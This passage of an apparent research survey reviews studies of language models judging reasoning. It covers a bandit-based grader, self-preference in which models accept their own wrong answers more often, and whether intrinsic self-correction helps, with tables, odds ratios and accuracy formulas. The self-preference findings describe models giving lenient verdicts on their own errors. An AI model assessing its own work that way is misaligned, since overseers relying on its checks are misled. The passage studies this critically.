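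This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among several slot machines. After rating every mark once, the program picks the mark $g$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_g + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings, $t$ is the round, and $c$ is a constant (0.25 in the main experiment). The first term favors marks that have done well, and the second favors marks with few ratings. Suppose a mark of 6 gets a rating of 1 in the first eight rounds, a mark of 3 gets 0.75, and the rest do worse. The program tries 6 again. If the new rating is only 0.25, the average for 6 drops to 0.625 and its total to about 1.00. The total for 3 is now about 1.29, so the program looks at 3 next. One enthusiastic rating is therefore not enough to settle the grade.

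Ospanov and colleagues compared this with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings that used Ma and colleagues' instructions:

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error, majority vote | Average error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
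| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The reported improvement of 26.4% is the average of the four relative gains in kappa. The method brought the three weaker judges closer to the best one, whose kappa did not change. Its clearest effect was to make judges less generous. Having to defend a mark of 2 as well as a mark of 6 may make a judge look for faults it would otherwise overlook, although Qwen3.5-27B overcorrected.

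The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model writes and rates each case against them. Competition organizers routinely produce both, but a referee checking a new theorem has neither. On Trojan-Bench, no judge scored above 0.53 when it had neither.

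## Is a model more lenient towards its own reasoning?

When language models compare answers, they often choose their own more often than they should. Researchers call this self-preference. At least three explanations give the same raw result:

- **Style.** The model likes its own wording, layout or way of arguing.
- **A shared blind spot.** The misunderstanding that led the model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right when the model checks it.
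- **Merit.** The model's answers really are better than the alternatives.

The right remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. Rewriting answers in a neutral style would help if the judge prefers its own style, but a different judge is needed if it misses the kinds of errors it makes itself. If its own answers are better, no remedy is needed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied open-ended tasks and tried to reduce self-preference by changing response style and the data used in a model's later training. Because these tasks have no answer key, it is hard to rule out that a model prefers its own answers because they are better.

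### Telling the explanations apart

If judges see only wrong answers, a model can't be accepting its own answers more often because they are more often correct. It might still accept many of its own wrong answers because it is lenient with every model, or because its errors fool every judge. To rule out both explanations, several models have to judge the same wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them.

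For two models $A$ and $B$, let $a_{JG}$ be the share of $G$'s wrong answers that judge $J$ accepts. The extra acceptance that comes from judging one's own errors is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{AA} - a_{BA}) + (a_{BB} - a_{AB})\big].$$

Each bracket compares the two judges on the same set of wrong answers. $A$ can accept its own errors more often than $B$'s without favoring itself. Suppose $A$ accepts 80% of its own errors and 60% of $B$'s, while $B$ accepts 50% of $A$'s errors and 30% of its own. Both judges accept $A$'s errors 20 points more often than $B$'s, and $A$ is 30 points more lenient than $B$ on both sets, so $E$ is zero. If $B$ instead accepts 50% of its own errors, $E$ is 10 points.

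A positive $E$ still doesn't show whether the judge favors its own style or fails to see the error, since hiding the author's name doesn't hide the author's style. A further check uses cases where two models gave the same wrong answer in their own words. A judge that merely shares the mistake should accept both versions equally often.

### VeriMap: six models and their wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of this kind, although its framework, VeriMap, tests answers to questions about medical images rather than logical arguments. Six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh conversation, without being told which model wrote them. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

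On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To find out how much of this leniency was specific to a model's own errors, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for each judge's general leniency and for how acceptable each author's errors were. They expressed the remaining effect as an odds ratio.

The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If a judge accepts 70% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of acceptance are $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$. An odds ratio of 2.32 for its own wrong answers raises those odds to about 5.41, which is a probability of $5.41/6.41 \approx 84\%$. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises them to about 19.9, which is a probability of about 95%. The judge would then accept its own wrong answers about 1.4 times as often as other models' wrong answers, not 8.53 times as often.

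The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all six were statistically significant. The last two columns of the table come from a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They show, in percentage points, how much more often the judge accepted an answer when it had written that answer itself.

| Judge | Odds ratio, own errors (95% interval) | Own wrong answers | Own right answers |
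|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | +18.7 | +4.8 |

All six models also favored their own right answers. On average, the extra acceptance was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers than for right ones (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), but much of that difference comes from Gemma-4, and without it the average is 3.3 points. A simple explanation for both columns would be that a judge tends to accept any answer it would have given, right or wrong.

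Another experiment supports that account. Jin and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again without showing the model its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a recount of 1,503 cases, with correctness rescored, only 8% of the new answers were right. A style preference can't explain this, because the model couldn't see its earlier wording.

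Hiding the original answer didn't make checking stricter. Jin and colleagues had the models solve each question again without seeing that answer, then accept it if the two answers matched. The models accepted about 90% of wrong answers this way, against about 73% with ordinary checking in the same comparison. These findings suggest that a model has the same blind spots when judging as when solving. But a model often gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and this repetition alone doesn't prove why it accepts the answer as a judge. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open and say that style may also contribute.

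### Problems with known answers

Researchers can directly check whether answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH-500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). The researchers showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names.

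Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. Among the MATH-500 pairs with exactly one right answer, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. For example, the judge might be right in 95 of 100 such pairs and the other model in the remaining 5. If the judge votes for itself in 92 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then 92 of its 96 votes for itself (96%) are correct, even though it votes for itself in 80% of the pairs where it is wrong.

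On MATH-500 and MMLU, the better a model was at solving the problems, the more often it defended the errors it did make. Chen and colleagues see this as overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that a strong model fails mainly on hard questions, where it may be unable to recognize the right answer regardless of who wrote the wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They kept the question and the correct answer the same, but replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from another model. If the judge picks the other model's wrong answer as often as it picked its own, authorship had nothing to do with its earlier choice. The table shows averages for the same eleven judges, calculated from the published figures for each.

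| Test | Chance of choosing own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49.1 | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| MBPP+ | 32.7 | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |

Most of the apparent self-preference was ordinary misjudgment. Only about 10% of it exceeded the control across nine datasets, which also covered reading comprehension, translation and general requests. In the study's rerun of the news-summary experiments by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about 20 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries.

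The remaining excess is concentrated in some of the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's excess was 20.0 points on MATH-500 and 19.3 on MMLU, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 23.3 on MMLU. These figures are based on few questions (20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500), and all eleven models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current judges.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the check using only replacement responses that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. This suggests that a shared wrong answer isn't the whole explanation, and that a judge may also favor its own style or route to the answer. VeriMap's re-solving experiment suggests the opposite, so the relative influence of style and blind spots may differ between tasks.

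The two studies differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that models defended their wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained for long reasoning defended them least often. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and the Qwen models' excess tended to grow. These findings can both be right, because reasoning can help a judge recognize wrong answers in general, which lowers the rate Chen and colleagues measured, without changing how the judge treats its own errors compared with others'.

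A judge has less opportunity to favor its own answers when it is given the correct one. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested four models on questions whose answers are phrases from a given text, and supplied the correct phrase to the judge. It counted self-preference only when a model accepted its own answer and every other judge rejected it. Such cases were uncommon for Llama 3.1 8B and rarer for the other three models. However, this definition would miss errors that several judges share.

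### Proofs and logic problems

Hard2Verify contains the most relevant evidence on long written reasoning, because the three models that wrote its proofs also graded them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had trouble spotting the errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini probably missed them because they were harder to spot, not because it was lenient towards its own work.

The results for correct steps fit self-preference better. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted correct steps more often when it had written them, which suggests that Gemini's lower rate isn't just because GPT-5's steps are harder to follow. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less than Gemini's depending on which model wrote the steps, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is the more reliable critic of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, regardless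 of which model wrote them.

On these proofs, the clearest sign of self-preference is that models are less likely to reject their own sound steps, which is a benefit. The test doesn't show that they accept more of their own unsound steps, but with only three models and 200 solutions, it could have missed a small effect. Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader, which runs on o3, also had a higher error rate on o3's proofs, but that too could be because those proofs are hard to grade.

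Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, covered far more models, with 21 judges in the main comparison. The nine tasks include Sudoku, competition mathematics and 3SAT, a logic problem that asks which statements to make true so that a whole formula is true. Each judge worked through the solution before giving a verdict. The study measures how much a judge would help if a model kept producing solutions until the judge accepted one:

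$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}.$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and its judge accepts 90% of right answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of wrong answers, then $0.54/(0.54+0.16) \approx 77\%$ of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points.

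Self-checking gave the smallest gains, checking within a model family gave somewhat larger ones, and checking across families gave the largest. Gains also shrank as the solver's and judge's solutions became more alike. Checking helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on tasks that depend on factual recall.

Judges that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but the averages don't isolate their effect, because a strong judge's own errors come from a strong solver, while the errors from other families include those of weak models, which are easier to spot. VeriMap's statistical model adjusts for this difference. The gain is also limited, since a model that is right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 points.

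Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why recent models gain little from checking their own solutions: they may have already checked their work while solving, leaving few errors they can catch. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation would account for a second check being unhelpful even if the models don't favor their own reasoning.

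### Accepting a correction

A model that favored its own work might also resist changes to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of this in a test on four mid-range models. The models had to follow simple instructions, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 faulty drafts, a program confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

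Authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so authors were, if anything, more willing to accept corrections. Of the 39 reasons authors gave for rejecting an edit, 38 were objections to the edit itself, for example that it spoiled the rhyme of a limerick, and one was a preference for the original.

Guey and Bougault acknowledge that their result depends partly on which outside models judged each draft. Authors from all four families rejected 14% to 18% of edits, while the outsiders' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%. Llama's and Claude's drafts happened to get strict outside judges, which made the authors' own rejection rates look low by comparison. GPT-4o-mini rejected 4.9 percentage points more edits to its own drafts than the outsiders did, although that difference is within the margin of error.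 Having every other model judge every draft would remove the problem.

The finding is also compatible with VeriMap's. The edit shows the model what to change in its own text, so it doesn't have to find the mistake itself, and it is unlikely to have a blind spot for a rule about capital letters. Finding an error unaided is harder. Self-Correction Bench, covered in the next section, tests this by comparing errors in a model's own text with the same errors from elsewhere.

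### A model's verdict on itself as a confidence signal

A judge can be too lenient with its own answers and still be useful, as long as it is more confident in the right ones than in the wrong ones. A system could then pass low-confidence questions to a person and answer the rest. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this approach on five small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and a second prompt asked it whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true".

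The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Uniform leniency doesn't lower AUROC, because adding the same amount to every confidence value leaves the score unchanged. Phalod compared the result with a signal that needs no second prompt, based on the average probability the model had given to the words or word pieces in its chosen answer.

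| Model | Science questions, cheaper signal | Science questions, self-check | Misconceptions, cheaper signal | Misconceptions, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | lower | higher | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | slightly lower | slightly higher | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | higher | lower | 0.614 | 0.494 |

The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school-level problems, and the misconceptions come from TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with a popular falsehood. Self-checking worked very well for Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, but on the misconceptions it did worse than the signal that needs less compute for three of the four models in the table. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means it usually gave its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. A model that has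 learned a popular falsehood is likely to mark it correct when it checks its own answer. That would be another blind spot, though Phalod cautions that the two test sets differ in more than the type of error.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt described the task as an audit, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on misconceptions rose from 0.548 to 0.620, just above the score from the answer's log-probabilities. The large gain for Qwen2.5-7B is partly due to a weak baseline, since 0.555 is barely better than guessing. Adding up the answer's log-probabilities instead of averaging them often gave a stronger signal with no extra computation, especially on misconceptions. All of these tests used short answer options, so they don't show whether a model's confidence in a long argument is as informative.

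## Does asking a model to check and correct its own reasoning help?

The simplest way to have a model correct its own answer is to show it the answer, ask it to look for mistakes, and keep whatever it writes next. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Tests since 2023 have found large gains, large losses and no change in accuracy, sometimes with the same model. The results differ partly because the change in accuracy depends on how many of the first answers were right.

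### What a second look adds and removes

To correct itself, a model has to detect that an answer is wrong, locate the faulty step, and repair it. It can skip locating the step by solving the whole problem again, so the calculation below counts locating as part of repairing. The model can also misclassify a correct answer as wrong and replace it with an incorrect one.

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at the start. The model notices a share $n$ of its wrong answers and repairs a share $r$ of those. It doubts a share $d$ of its right answers and spoils a share $s$ of those. The change in accuracy is then

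$$\Delta = \underbrace{(1-a)\,n\,r}_{\text{repaired}} \;-\; \underbrace{a\,d\,s}_{\text{spoiled}}.$$

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same formula with different symbols. Suppose a reviewer notices 50% of errors and repairs half of them, and doubts 10% of right answers and spoils 80% of those. Starting from 80% accuracy,

$$\Delta = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.050 - 0.064 = -0.014,$$

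a loss of 1.4 points. Starting from 40%,

$$\Delta = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.150 - 0.032 = +0.118,$$

a gain of 11.8 points. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. It breaks even at a starting accuracy of $nr/(nr+ds) = 0.25/0.33$, or about 76%, and does harm above that. As a judge, it would have a balanced accuracy of 70%, so even a judge that is clearly better than chance can make a good model worse.

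Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many wrong answers 29 open models corrected when revising, and how many right answers they spoiled. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-70B, tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model spoiled 19% of its right answers, and the 70B model only 5%. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell by 1.1, because the 8B model started at 17% accuracy and had far more wrong answers to correct than the 70B model, which started at 89%.

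A starting score of 17% is very low for that model on such easy problems, and some gains of this kind may have little to do with reasoning. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, the scoring program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. If a second attempt does state an answer, it looks like a correction. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from those where the program could read both answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability had a larger effect than changes in the answers. They also made models state an answer in a fixed format from reasoning the models had already written. Across 14 combinations, this removed a median of 71% of the apparent effect that readable answers could not account for. Zhang's paper doesn't separate changes in readability from changes in answers for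 Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unclear how much of the 25.5-point gain comes from better reasoning.

### The first doubts

Early reports of self-correction were optimistic. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of them relied on knowing the right answer. Those experiments compared each answer with the known solution and stopped asking for revisions once the model got it right. In the formula, this sets $n$ to 1 and $d$ to 0, so accuracy cannot fall. It also helps on multiple-choice questions because a model that learns its choice is wrong can pick another option.

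Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that help. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. The figures are percentage accuracies, and the last column is for two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, right answers protected | Revised, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
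| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All of the gains became losses. GPT-4 was tested on only 100 or 200 questions per test, so its smaller losses could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them. The model gave up right answers too easily, which is the opposite of judging its own work leniently.

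Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier work had used weak first prompts or unfair comparisons. In a task of writing text under constraints, self-correction had appeared to raise the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the instructions for revising described the task more fully than the original instructions did. When they put the full description in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. In other work, having several copies of a model debate a problem beat a single answer, but the debate used many more responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a majority vote scored 88.2%.

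### Locating and repairing errors

Huang and colleagues blamed the losses on poor judgment of which answers were wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested this explanation by measuring how well models find errors separately from how well they fix them. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake in each trace, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in only 52.87% of the traces.

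To test repair, they told the program where the mistake was. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step until it differed from the original, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated the process from a random step. These are the results, in per cent:

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
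| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The last column includes right answers because some of them had flawed traces, which the program also sent back for rewriting. Knowing the mistake's location helped on every task, but "can correct them" overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The procedure also shows little about deliberate repair, because the model only had to write a different step, without working out what was wrong with the original.

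Tyen and colleagues make the same point about starting accuracy with the object-tracking task. At the repair and spoiling rates in the table, correction would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%, even if the model were told exactly where the mistakes are.

Models can also repair errors that they don't report noticing. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models review their wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong and GPT-3.5 identified 82%, but they repaired about the same share when asked to revise (29% and 27%). Claude probably made its repairs by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions and so could not count false alarms.

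Li also reports that the strongest model, DeepSeek, repaired the smallest share of its errors (17%), and attributes this to its errors being "deeper". That is plausible, but DeepSeek repaired 5 of only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its repair rate (6% to 35%) includes the other two models' rates. Li claims that hints about an error's location hurt all three models, but the hints, which the models wrote themselves, lowered the repair rate only for GPT-3.5 and Claude. DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8.

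### Tasks where revision helps

Newer models do better, but the size of the improvement depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on puzzles, reasoning questions and word games. The puzzles were satisfiability problems (SAT), the family that includes 3SAT. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and the table covers its multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

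| Model | SAT, before | SAT, after | BBEH, before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | BBEH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.62 | 64.96 | 27.75 | 8.50 | 9.75 | 26.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64 | 93.59 | 35.00 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63 | 92.74 | 39.00 | 7.00 | 3.25 | 42.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68 | 82.91 | 42.00 | 15.50 | 9.75 | 47.75 |
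| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.00 | 100.00 | 84.00 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 85.07 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much activity a small net change can hide. Its BBEH score barely moved, but

$$35.00 + 12.75 - 13.25 = 34.50,$$

so revision changed the correctness of 26% of its answers. It repaired about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38% of its right ones. On the SAT puzzles, the same model repaired about 73% of its wrong answers and spoiled none.

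This is probably because a SAT answer is easy to check. The model puts the proposed values into the formula, and the answer is right if and only if every part comes out true. A multiple-choice question about a complicated situation has no such test, and some of Haiku's right answers were presumably guesses, which it could easily replace with wrong ones when it guessed again. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to verify answers in each BBEH task. Across the tasks, that rating had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision.

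They compared revised answers only with first answers, so the study lacks the baseline Huang and colleagues call for, one that uses the same amount of computation. Some of the SAT gain might come from trying again. But random retrying would not explain why the models so rarely replaced right answers with wrong ones on SAT. None of the five did so on more than 2.1% of all the questions in the test.

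In Zhang's larger set of open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Corr2Cause is the closest of the three to judging an argument, and revision raised accuracy on it more often than it lowered it. For this test, the models were instructed to ignore world knowledge and check whether the statements supported the claim, which may have made them less likely to accept a conclusion because it was believable.

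The wording of a review instruction can by itself change the result, and it partly determines whether a model keeps or abandons its answer. Zhang gave eleven models five instructions for reviewing the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. When instructions pushed the models to change their answers, the models abandoned more right answers and didn't correct enough wrong ones to compensate.

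### The same error in two places

None of these experiments shows whether a model treats its own errors differently from anyone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer.

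The test material ranges from trivial questions to 1,313 grade-school solutions with planted errors and 448 harder solutions with real errors by another model. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

$B$ is 0 when the error's location makes no difference and 1 when the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer to 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, so $B = 1 - 0.427/0.997 \approx 0.57$. Its average $B$ over the three sets was 0.414, compared with 0.645 for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

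The models corrected the same errors when they came from the user, so lack of knowledge can't explain this gap. Tsui attributes it to the models having seen few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. In several standard collections of training conversations, the median number of words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" per example is zero, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test was on mathematics but most of the examples were not, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

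Adding the single word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every item in the test contains an error, so the word is always a good hint, and the test measures repairs but not spoiled answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some evidence on both. After a cue to reconsider, models changed 50,574 mathematics answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, or about two repairs for every spoiled answer. On crosswords, the counts were nearly equal (5,380 and 5,004).

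The 64.5% figure also comes from an unusual situation. The model has to interrupt its own reply unprompted, whereas a model answering a user has a new turn in which to comment. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears. When someone asks a model to review its earlier answer, that answer usually arrives in a new message, so the blind spot may be much smaller.

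The planted errors are also often ones that the model would not have made itself. Tsui therefore took errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. They could have caught these errors in their own reasoning but didn't. In the other 90% or so of cases, presenting the error as the user's made no difference, either because the model lacked the knowledge or because it reasoned its way to the same mistake again. This fits VeriMap's finding that errors a model has accepted tend to persist over further rounds.

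### Signs of error inside the model

A model may have more information about its mistakes than its verdicts show. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge each answer, and then answer again. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2% because the model rejected so few of its right answers.

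Some of the gain came from errors that the model had not flagged. Out of every 100 wrong answers, the model changed about 31 that it had flagged (97% of those it flagged) and about 18 that it had confirmed (27% of those it confirmed). Roughly a third of the changes in each group corrected the answer, so about a third of all the repairs were to answers that the model had just called correct.

The researchers then examined the model's activations at the line break directly after its answer, before it had read the request to check. From these activations alone, a simple classifier could predict which wrong answers the model would flag, with an AUROC of 0.958 (0.5 is guessing). The best prediction from the model's visible behavior, including its stated confidence, scored 0.715. The activations also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (0.614), while visible behavior did not help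 (0.475). In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, the corresponding figures were 0.774 and 0.568.

The signal also affects the model's verdict on its answer. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of its answer, it could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing those activations while leaving the answer intact had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information.

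A system could use such a signal to ask for a second attempt only when it is likely to help, which would lower $d$ without lowering $n$. However, the experiment used short factual answers with no written reasoning. Unlike a wrong fact, which sits in one place, an invalid step may look fine until the reader compares it with premises many lines earlier. The experiment doesn't test whether the activations reflect this kind of error.

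### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer. On Tsui's test their blind spot is small and sometimes negative, which means they recover slightly more often from errors in their own reply than from errors elsewhere. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B it was −3% on grade-school problems, compared with 69% for the ordinary model it came from. The smaller 8B version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, so reasoning at length doesn't always remove it.

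Reasoning models are worse at correcting an answer once they have reached it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did after an answer first appeared in their reasoning, using 3,427 mathematics traces from each model. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These checks made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The 2% figure understates how well the checks work, because it counts checks of answers that were already right. It also leaves out mistakes that a model caught before it reached an answer, and most useful self-correction may happen at that stage.

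In a smaller analysis, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 fixed five answers when it rechecked them, in each case by correcting the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and made three correct answers wrong.

Models again handle planted errors differently from natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic slips such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the traces of four open reasoning models. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer after reasoning that ended in a wrong result in 55% to 78% of cases. Without planted errors, this happened in at most 1.9% of problems. Wrong reasoning was itself rare, so the share of wrong traces that still led to a right answer is a fairer measure. By the published counts, that share was 5% to 11%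 for the four models. These models can thus recover from a slip they would not have made, but they seldom recover from their own mistakes, like the smaller models in Tsui's test of natural errors.

The triggers for self-correction may explain why. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) took traces that started down a wrong path but reached the right answer, and sorted them by what came before the change of course. In 78% of Qwen3-14B's 622 such traces, the model changed course after a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the other 22%, it did so without one. An invalid step with a believable conclusion may never produce a contradiction, so the most common trigger for self-correction would be missing in the same cases where judges tend to fail.

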